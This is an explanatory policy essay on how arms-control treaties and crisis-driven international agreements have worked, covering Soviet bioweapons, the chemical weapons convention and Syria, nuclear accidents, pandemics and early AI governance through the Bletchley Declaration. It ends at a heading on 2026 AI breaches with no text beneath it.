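Other governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in autumn 1992, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

In March 1990 the United States and Britain demanded that the Soviet Union end its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed the demand, without success. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. He was also losing control of the country, and his military was lying to him about the programme. By then the Soviet Union had probably begun destroying its stockpile, a step its leaders had been discussing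 since 1986, but it meant to keep the rest of the programme.

The two sides visited some of each other's sites in 1991. In January, American and British experts toured four Soviet institutes, saw equipment for testing germ aerosols, and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts denied it. In December, Alibek toured former American weapons plants with a Soviet delegation, and he later said the derelict buildings convinced him that the United States had ended its weapons programme. These visits suggest that inspections can be informative even when the equipment also has peaceful uses.

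In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. In September, after further defections, Russia signed the Trilateral Statement with the United States and Britain, a non-binding accord that promised access to Russia's military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on visits until they ended in 1996.

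The civilian side went better. American and European governments paid Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to switch to peaceful research, and the payments gave Western officials access to the sites. Newly independent Kazakhstan let American contractors dismantle an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, warned that the programme's legacy posed a serious risk of proliferation, and unpaid scientists were an obvious target for other countries. Fifteen years later, Leitenberg found that virtually no proliferation had taken place. It is unclear how much the funding contributed to this, because nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their skills without it.

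The collapse of the Soviet Union probably did far more than the Biological Weapons Convention to shrink the country's biological weapons programme. The collapse had this effect where a new state took over a site or an institute needed foreign money, but not where the same officers stayed in charge. Because the convention made the programme illegal, Western governments could argue that Moscow was already obliged to end it. That argument failed with Gorbachev, but it helped get Yeltsin, who wanted Western support, to admit to the programme.

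### What remains uncertain about Russia

Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could tell whether offensive work had continued there. He was also troubled by a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. One word is weak evidence of a programme, but the Russian government had not explained it by 2014.

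Since 2021 the State Department has gone further in its yearly compliance reports and assessed that Russia has an offensive programme. The published reports don't include the evidence for this. Satellite pictures from 2024 show large new buildings at one of the military laboratories, in Sergiev Posad near Moscow. Their design suggests laboratories for dangerous germs, which defensive research also requires.

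### What the chemical convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Each member has to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and then destroy both. The treaty also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declared stocks, watch their destruction, and inspect civilian factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. Any member can ask for a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

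The convention has an enforcement mechanism much like the Montreal Protocol's. Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with countries that stay out. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales a year if the United States did not join.

Eight countries have declared chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, which together made up most of the total. Both countries had a poor record of compliance, missing the original deadline of 2007 and the final extension to 2012. But Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, which completed the destruction of declared stocks worldwide.

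But the two governments had started before the convention existed. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, partly because it was about to get a new type. In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed a binding agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Based on the stocks they later declared, that would have removed about 58,000 of their 68,000 tonnes, or 85%. On this reckoning, the convention added only the destruction of the last 10,000 tonnes and of the roughly 4,500 tonnes that other countries declared.

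The convention probably added more than this, because the 1990 agreement never took effect. Russia said it could not afford the work, and the United States and other countries paid for much of Russia's largest destruction plant. They might have paid without the convention, as the United States did for dismantling Soviet missiles, but the convention set a deadline and provided inspectors to confirm the results. The United States would probably have destroyed most of its old stock anyway. It would have been less likely to destroy all of it, because until 1991 Bush wanted to keep a small reserve. He dropped that demand to help negotiators finish the convention.

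India is a clearer case of the treaty's effect. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that neither had chemical weapons. After joining the treaty, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes in 1997, and by 2009 it had destroyed the stockpile under inspection. No war or change of government forced this disclosure. India apparently chose to admit the stockpile rather than stay outside the treaty or risk being caught making a false declaration.

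Inspectors can confirm the destruction only of weapons they know about. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A few grams for an assassination are far easier to hide than thousands of tonnes for a war, so Russia may have kept the ability to poison individuals even if the treaty ended its ability to fight a chemical war.

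### Syria from 2013 to 2024

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The attack killed roughly 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Syria had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for sixteen years, but it joined within a month of the attack, under American and Russian pressure and to avoid the strikes, according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Euronews, 2026).

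Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried them all out of the country by mid-2014. Other countries then destroyed them, partly aboard an American ship in the Mediterranean. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production sites that Syria had declared.

Probably neither the threat nor the treaty would have achieved this alone. Syria had refused to join the treaty for years when nobody threatened it. Barack Obama later said that missile strikes could have damaged Assad but not eliminated the chemical weapons, and bombing a store of nerve agent can also spread it. The convention offered Assad a way to avoid the strikes, and the OPCW had inspectors who knew how to count and remove the stock. As in the invented table at the start, much of the benefit came from the combination, so there is no single way to divide it between the treaty and the threat.

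Assad had not given up all his chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators found that his forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 onwards and used sarin again in 2017. Countries don't have to declare ordinary chlorine, which has many civilian uses, although using it as a weapon breaks the treaty. The sarin was harder to explain, because Syria had supposedly handed over all the ingredients. The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons since 2014 and raised 26 issues about it, of which Syria resolved only seven.

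The doubts had few consequences. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that named the attackers. American missiles hit a Syrian air base that April, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites a year later. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Assad still didn't correct the declaration. The original threat had worked because he believed American strikes were days away, and the later penalties did him much less harm.

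### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the organisation now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May. Since March 2025 its teams have visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and copied thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

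L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports that by autumn inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. Syria got its voting rights back in July. Much of the search remains, and nineteen of the original issues were still open in May. Inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks in the spring because of threats to their safety, and 75 undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone had accounted for them.

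A change of government therefore revealed in about a year what twelve years of inspections had not. Something similar happened in Libya, which joined the convention in 2004. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared its mustard gas but hid some filled shells, which the new authorities reported after his fall in 2011.

Even so, the convention made the change of government in Syria more useful for disarmament. The new rulers inherited the treaty's obligations, and the OPCW already had staff who had studied the programme for a decade and a list of unresolved questions. The new government could also open sites to a body that other countries trusted, which would show them that it was cooperating. If Assad had never joined, about 1,300 more tonnes of chemical weapons material might have been in his depots when the army fled, in a country with several armed groups.

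### Talks on verifying the biological convention

From 1995, governments negotiated a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

The first of those objections is serious, because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, and a government could destroy the evidence quickly. UN inspectors partly overcame this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They noticed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made germ weapons, but admitted loading them into bombs and missiles only after a senior official defected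 the next month. The inspectors had unusual powers, which Iraq had to accept because it had lost the war, and they still needed a defector for part of the story. A voluntary system would have weaker powers, so it would probably find less, but it could make a large programme like Biopreparat much harder to hide.

Talks resumed after a 2022 review conference set up a working group on verification and six other subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's ninth session, in August 2026, as its second to last. Delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology. They had five days of negotiation left to finish a report for the next review conference, in 2027.

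The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in a video message that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that artificial intelligence and new biotechnology make the means to develop such weapons easier to get. Even if the group agrees on verification, it can only recommend it. The review conference would have to accept the recommendation, and governments would then need to negotiate the details.

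### Programmes that never began

Guterres credited the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than fifty years. He may be right, but there may also have been no catastrophe because germs make poor weapons, as Nixon believed. The convention did not stop every country that signed it from pursuing biological weapons. South Africa joined in 1975 and started a secret chemical and biological programme in the early 1980s. Iraq, which signed in 1972, also had a programme.

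The convention may still influence governments through stigma. No state openly admits to having biological weapons, while nuclear powers parade their missiles. A secret programme is harder to run, because the army can't train openly with the weapons and any scientist might defect. But the stigma is older than the convention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, also a binding treaty, had already banned the use of germ weapons, and people feared deliberate disease long before that.

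The convention also gives other governments a clear violation to cite once someone exposes a programme. Without it, the Soviet project that Pasechnik revealed would have been alarming but legal, and Washington and London would have had no legal basis for demanding that Moscow stop.

The convention's most valuable effect would be on governments that considered a programme and decided against it, but outsiders usually cannot see such decisions. Suppose 40 countries could start a programme, and the convention lowers the share that do from 15% to 10% (invented figures), leaving four programmes instead of six. If outsiders discover half of all programmes, they will count two on average instead of three, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Two fewer germ weapons programmes would be a large benefit, but outsiders could not detect it by counting known programmes. Researchers might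 find evidence in government archives if officials who advised against a programme recorded whether the convention was one of their reasons.

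## When do disasters and crises lead to agreements?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention soon after the Ghouta attack. Yet when Iraqi forces killed several thousand people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, other governments did little beyond condemning the attack. Political scientists have tried to explain why only some disasters change policy. Most of this research is about domestic laws, but parts of it also apply to treaties.

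### Why attention is not enough

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Washington acts on some problems and ignores others. He described three largely independent "streams". In the first, officials come to see some conditions as problems because a statistic worsens, a programme fails or something terrible happens. In the second, experts and campaigners develop proposals. In the third, politics shifts with elections, lobbying and public opinion. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when an urgent problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide.

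Proposals often exist before the problems they solve. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon took this idea from a 1972 theory that compared decision-making to a garbage can. What he called policy entrepreneurs, people who have promoted a proposal for years, have to present it as the answer to the new problem while the window is open. The American nuclear cuts of 1991 fit this account well, since the Soviet coup made the danger urgent but most of the ideas were years old.

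The theory may fit too many cases. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, considers its flexibility a weakness and says most scholars apply it superficially. If a disaster leads to a law, a researcher can say that the three streams came together, and if it doesn't, that one of them was missing. The theory can fail a test only if researchers decide in advance what counts as a workable proposal or favourable politics.

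In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and made one part of the theory more precise by defining a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of future harm), it affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much effect.

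*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reports that many disasters fail to mobilise people for change. It adds that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, because it may just give more money to existing programmes. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a 2019 conference draft, Birkland called his own earlier theory "rather mechanistic". He now thinks that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but can't create a new policy by itself. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution law.

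The best statistical test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which used the scores from 1 to 5 that 85 governments gave themselves on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual between 2007 and 2011 did not improve their scores more over the next four years, and if anything improved slightly less. Unlike most research on crises, the study includes disasters after which nothing changed. However, governments may rate themselves too generously, and the study is about national policy rather than treaties.

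### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and partly melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to *When have warning shots led to international agreements?* in The Option Space, an AI policy newsletter. The American regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules but negotiated no treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could fix the failings it exposed without other countries' help.

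International cooperation was already developing, though slowly. Nordic countries had signed a binding agreement on emergency help in 1963, and the IAEA had sent its members model texts in 1967, according to its *Bulletin* of autumn 1986. Neighbouring European countries signed agreements to warn each other about accidents. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA issued non-binding guidelines on mutual assistance and on which accidents to report.

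The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May, the IAEA's board decided to convene government experts to draft two binding treaties, taking existing guidelines into account (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). Both treaties opened for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to report an accident if the radioactive release could endanger people in another state. The Convention on Assistance sets out how states request and offer help.

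Governments could agree so quickly partly because the treaties required so little of them. A government that promises to warn its neighbours of an accident does not have to do anything until one happens. Several governments called for notification of all nuclear accidents that affect radiological safety, but the IAEA's members only took note of their statements. States still do not have to report accidents that have little effect abroad. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident, and the levels outside Russia were probably too low to oblige it to report one.

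The risk of another Chernobyl fell mainly for reasons other than the two conventions, neither of which makes a reactor less likely to explode. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, and in 1989 plant operators around the world formed an association to inspect one another's plants, modelled on the American institute. The European Union made Lithuania close its two Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of membership. Governments also signed a binding Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, under which they review one another's reports but face no penalties.

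In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident got the top rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed adding stricter design rules to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. The United States and Russia, among others, opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the convention's parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Most of the fallout had landed in the Pacific, so few governments had to answer to angry citizens.

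Fukushima also came after governments had already written the easy treaties. By 2011 they had a general duty to warn one another of nuclear accidents, which they had lacked when Chernobyl happened in 1986. The remaining issue, how other countries build and run their reactors, was harder to agree on. Counting new treaties therefore tends to underrate the influence of later disasters in the same field. Much of the practical response to Fukushima was national or European. Japan set up a new regulator, and the EU tested its reactors against extreme events and tightened its binding safety law in 2014.

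### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders' messages took hours to arrive, and Nikita Khrushchev announced his decision to withdraw the missiles on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed a binding memorandum to set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

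Both ideas were older than the crisis. The three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States had proposed a direct line in the spring of 1962. People had worried about fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The talks had stalled over inspections, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The crisis did not solve that problem, so negotiators left underground tests out. In June 1963, before the final talks began, John F. Kennedy also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not.

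Fallout declined steeply after the treaty, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew for more than twenty years. Both sides used the hotline during the Middle East war of 1967. The hotline probably made war by misunderstanding less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

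### The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008

When American mortgage lending collapsed, banks failed on both sides of the Atlantic and credit became hard to get. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. In 2010 bank regulators agreed Basel III, non-binding standards that countries write into their own law. It raised the minimum shareholder equity a bank must have from 2% of its assets, weighted by risk, to 7% including a buffer.

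After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could build on existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board replaced a forum that rich countries had set up in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia, and the committee behind Basel III had existed since 1974. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, also point out that every major economy was suffering at once and that experts largely agreed on how the crisis had spread.

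Basel III has led banks to hold much more capital to absorb losses. Some governments would have tightened their rules alone, but each had reason to fear that its banks would lose business to less regulated rivals, and a common standard reduced that fear. Some risky lending has moved to funds and other firms that Basel III doesn't cover. In 2019 American regulators also exempted many mid-sized banks from some of the rules, and one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

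The Great Depression shows that a shared economic crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation. Governments raised tariffs against each other, and in 1933 a London conference of 66 countries broke up after Franklin Roosevelt rejected a plan to stabilise currencies.

### SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in late 2002, killed nearly 800 people in about 30 countries and territories before health workers stopped it the following summer. China had concealed the outbreak for months. In 1995, governments had asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to revise the binding International Health Regulations, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revision was still unfinished when SARS began, and governments completed it in 2005.

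The new regulations require countries to report within 24 hours any outbreak that could become an international emergency, and allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports. The Option Space does not count them as a new binding treaty, because governments revised an old one, but the duties were new and binding. Their benefits were limited. Most countries missed the 2012 deadline for building the laboratories and surveillance the regulations require. When pneumonia cases appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the WHO found a local notice online and asked China to confirm it, as the new rules allowed, but it couldn't make China say how easily the disease spread.

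Scholars disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example, while DeLeo and colleagues think it developed too slowly, and over too wide an area, to fit Birkland's definition. Either way, the pandemic led to two agreements. In 2024 governments amended the health regulations to add a new alert level for pandemics, and the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. On 20 May 2025 governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, although it does not bind any country yet.

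Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines, according to WHO (2026). Countries that discover a dangerous pathogen are supposed to pass on samples and genetic data, and in return poorer countries get some of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. The main text sets a target of 20% of production during a pandemic, but governments have not agreed on how to enforce the exchange. After they finish the annex, sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

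African governments insist that both halves of the exchange happen together. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that they want samples and data to stay with the countries or regions that supply them, and companies to sign contracts before getting access. In May 2026 the WHO's members gave negotiators another year. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published after a round of talks in November, gives May 2027 as the new target.

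Negotiators disagree about whether the delay matters. In September, one of the people who shaped the original agreement warned that the process could lose momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That month, some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake, according to a report for an advocacy group that supports developing countries (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

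The Chernobyl conventions took five months, but the Pandemic Agreement still isn't open for signature almost seven years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. This is probably in large part because the Pandemic Agreement is deeper. Its sharing system would decide who gets scarce vaccines first and how much companies must give up, so governments have more reason to bargain hard. If depth does explain the delay, governments will find it easier to reach shallow agreements than deep ones while a crisis is still fresh, unless they have done most of the bargaining beforehand.

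### Five proposed conditions

The Option Space reviews Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and concludes that warning shots are more likely to lead to agreements when five conditions are already in place: a trusted institution can bring governments together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready to use. The table applies these conditions to a wider set of cases, and its scores are rough judgements.

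| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline and binding treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No agreement |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not until 1988 | Expected | Mostly | Partly | Binding treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding treaties |
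| Financial crisis, 2007–2008 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Non-binding standards |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No agreement |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Binding text, not in force |

Existing institutions seem to help states reach agreements much faster. The IAEA already had staff who could draft treaties, guidelines to work from, and both the Soviet Union and its rivals as members. But a small group can manage without such a body, as with the hotline and the test ban, which Washington and Moscow could settle almost between themselves.

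Clear causes and ready solutions seem less necessary for an agreement than The Option Space suggests. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the link between CFCs and the ozone hole was firmly established and before companies had done most of the research on substitutes, whereas The Option Space says that DuPont already had profitable alternatives.

Cross-border harm is a better predictor of agreements. It distinguishes Chernobyl, which led to international agreements, from Three Mile Island, which did not, and it partly explains the weaker response to Fukushima. But WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, crossed more borders than any reactor accident. It led to reforms in Britain, where it disrupted hospitals, but to very little action internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak international response on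 the lack of any institution with the authority to act.

The alignment of governments' interests is the condition that best matches the results, but it explains the least because the usual evidence for it is that they reached an agreement. It would be useful only if someone could assess it beforehand, for example from governments' negotiating positions before the crisis.

Five conditions are also a lot for only eight cases. Even if each condition is simply present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so the eight cases can easily all differ, and the list can be made to fit almost any set of outcomes. The Option Space says the conditions overlap and calls its list "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

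We can test the list on two events that its compilers didn't use. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil fouled beaches in Britain and France. The cause was obvious, the UN had a shipping agency, and by the end of 1969 governments had adopted two binding treaties, one on a coastal state's right to intervene and one on shipowners' liability. In November 1986 a warehouse fire at the chemical company Sandoz, near Basel, washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream. The countries on the river already had a joint commission, and within a year they adopted a non-binding programme to halve the main pollutants by 1995.

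Both cases fit the list. The countries in the Rhine programme mostly met their targets, although a binding treaty on chemicals in the river had achieved little since 1976. Ministers may have promised more because their promises were not binding. The collapse of heavy industry and the spread of sewage treatment plants also helped the countries meet the targets.

### Rules that were bad or did not last

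The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to some of the fastest international rule-making on record. On 28 September the UN Security Council issued a binding order for all member states to freeze terrorists' money and make financing terrorism a crime. A treaty against financing terrorism had existed since 1999, but only four states had ratified it. Within three years more than a hundred had.

The Security Council passed its far-reaching order in seventeen days, without working out how to correct mistakes. The order did not define terrorism, and some governments used it to justify laws against their opponents. The Council also added people to an existing list of suspects whose assets countries had to freeze, without showing those people the evidence or giving them a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because it violated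 his rights. The UN later appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints from people on the list.

National responses to a disaster can also increase other risks. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors within months and the rest later. Coal plants replaced part of the lost electricity. Their smoke kills people every year, while the German reactors had killed no member of the public. Closing the reactors may have made a rare disaster less likely while adding to deaths from air pollution, which are certain but less visible.

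Other arrangements end with the emergency. Governments and charities set up COVAX in 2020 to share COVID-19 vaccines fairly, but it fell short because rich countries had bought most of the early doses for themselves. It closed at the end of 2023, and negotiators are now trying to agree on a permanent replacement through the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

### Agreements made before any disaster

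Wilkinson and colleagues write that lasting systems of international rules "rarely emerge through foresight alone". They support this with Chernobyl and three detailed cases, all of them crises. This evidence can show that agreements sometimes follow crises, but not that agreements rarely come without them.

Several important treaties came before the disasters they were meant to prevent. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets any member with voting rights inspect any station. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1995 governments adopted a binding ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used one in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention is another example, although the Soviet Union broke it.

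States may have accepted these treaties because they did not badly want the things they gave up. An orbiting bomb, for example, is less accurate and harder to control than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union got around the Outer Space Treaty by deploying a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. Putting such a weapon in orbit would break the treaty.

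The Antarctic Treaty probably had more depth. Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping territory, and in 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party. An opening for agreement came from the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, which was a planned scientific programme rather than a disaster. Twelve countries set up research stations in Antarctica for it, and their governments then had to decide what would happen when the programme ended.

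Manulak (2022) argues that international institutions are hard to change because many governments must make the effort at the same time, and each hesitates to move before the others. A disaster helps by making them all pay attention at once, but a conference, an anniversary or an expiry date can do the same, and diplomats can schedule these.

A crisis can also strengthen an existing treaty. In 1988 the members of the Antarctic Treaty adopted rules that would have allowed mining. The following year an Argentine ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula and the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. France and Australia turned against the mining rules that year, and in 1991 the members signed a binding ban on mining instead.

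### Why nobody knows how often crises lead to agreements

The table sorts the main cases by whether a crisis came first and whether an agreement followed.

| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **After a crisis** | Cuban missile crisis, Torrey Canyon, Chernobyl, 2007–2008 financial crisis, SARS, COVID-19 (not yet in force) | 1918 influenza, Great Depression, Three Mile Island, WannaCry |
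| **Without a crisis** | Antarctica, outer space, blinding lasers | Cases that nobody has listed |

Six out of ten crises in the top row led to an agreement, but that is not a reliable rate for crises in general. The row includes only crises that writers remember, many of them because an agreement followed. Birkland makes the related point that researchers can judge how much attention an event commanded only by watching its effects. Estimating the true rate would require a list of crises drawn up by someone who did not know the results.

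Even a complete list of agreements would not show how often crises lead to agreements. Suppose that 12 of 20 agreements followed a crisis, and that there were 200 crises in all (invented figures). Most agreements would then have come after a crisis, but only 6% of crises would have led to an agreement.

To find out whether crises help, one would also need the bottom row of the table. A calm period here means a few years in which governments faced a danger but no crisis. If the other eight agreements came from 1,000 calm periods, the rate without a crisis is 0.8%, and a crisis makes an agreement more than seven times as likely. If they came from only 100, the rate is 8%, and crises seem to make agreements slightly less likely. Nobody can count these periods, because there is no natural limit to the dangers that governments could have negotiated about but did not.

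Coincidence also makes it hard to tell whether a crisis led to a treaty. Suppose crises in some field occur at random, about once in ten years, and have no effect on diplomacy. The chance that at least one falls in the five years before any given treaty is still 1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%, and the chance for the preceding ten years is 63%. Anyone who looks back far enough will find a crisis before almost every treaty, including those on Antarctica and outer space.

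Comparing similar problems would be more informative. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young asked why governments succeed in forming institutions for some cross-border problems and fail for others. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are fairly similar cases, because they involved the same industry and the same international agency seven years apart. But the accidents differed in fallout, death toll and the government responsible, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

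## What has moved AI policy so far?

Governments made their first international declarations on advanced AI within the past four years, and the technology's first serious accidents came in the same period, mostly in the second half of 2026. The order of events is easy to establish, but causation is harder to show, partly because several of the autumn's meetings were already scheduled when the accidents happened.

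### ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release was a technological shift rather than a disaster, but it showed officials and the public at the same time what AI language models could do.

Governments had started regulating AI before ChatGPT's release. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and China issued binding rules on AI-generated video and audio five days before ChatGPT appeared. The release mainly changed what the laws covered. The European Parliament added duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and in July 2023 China issued binding rules for chatbots offered to the public.

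ChatGPT probably did much to bring about the first international declaration on AI safety. In June 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit. At the summit on 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to go on meeting. The declaration is non-binding and contains no limits or inspections. Without ChatGPT, so many governments would probably not have sent ministers to discuss this subject in 2023.

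The more lasting result was Britain's institute for testing AI models. The government committed £100 million to it over two years, which is less than the major companies spend in a week, according to Chatham House.

A change of government undid much of the American response. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. At the AI summit in Paris the following month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

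ChatGPT's success also drew money into the race to build stronger models. Chatham House thinks this competition, especially between the United States and China, stalled talks on global rules. If so, ChatGPT's success, which led to the first declaration, also made a deeper agreement less likely.

### The breaches of 2026

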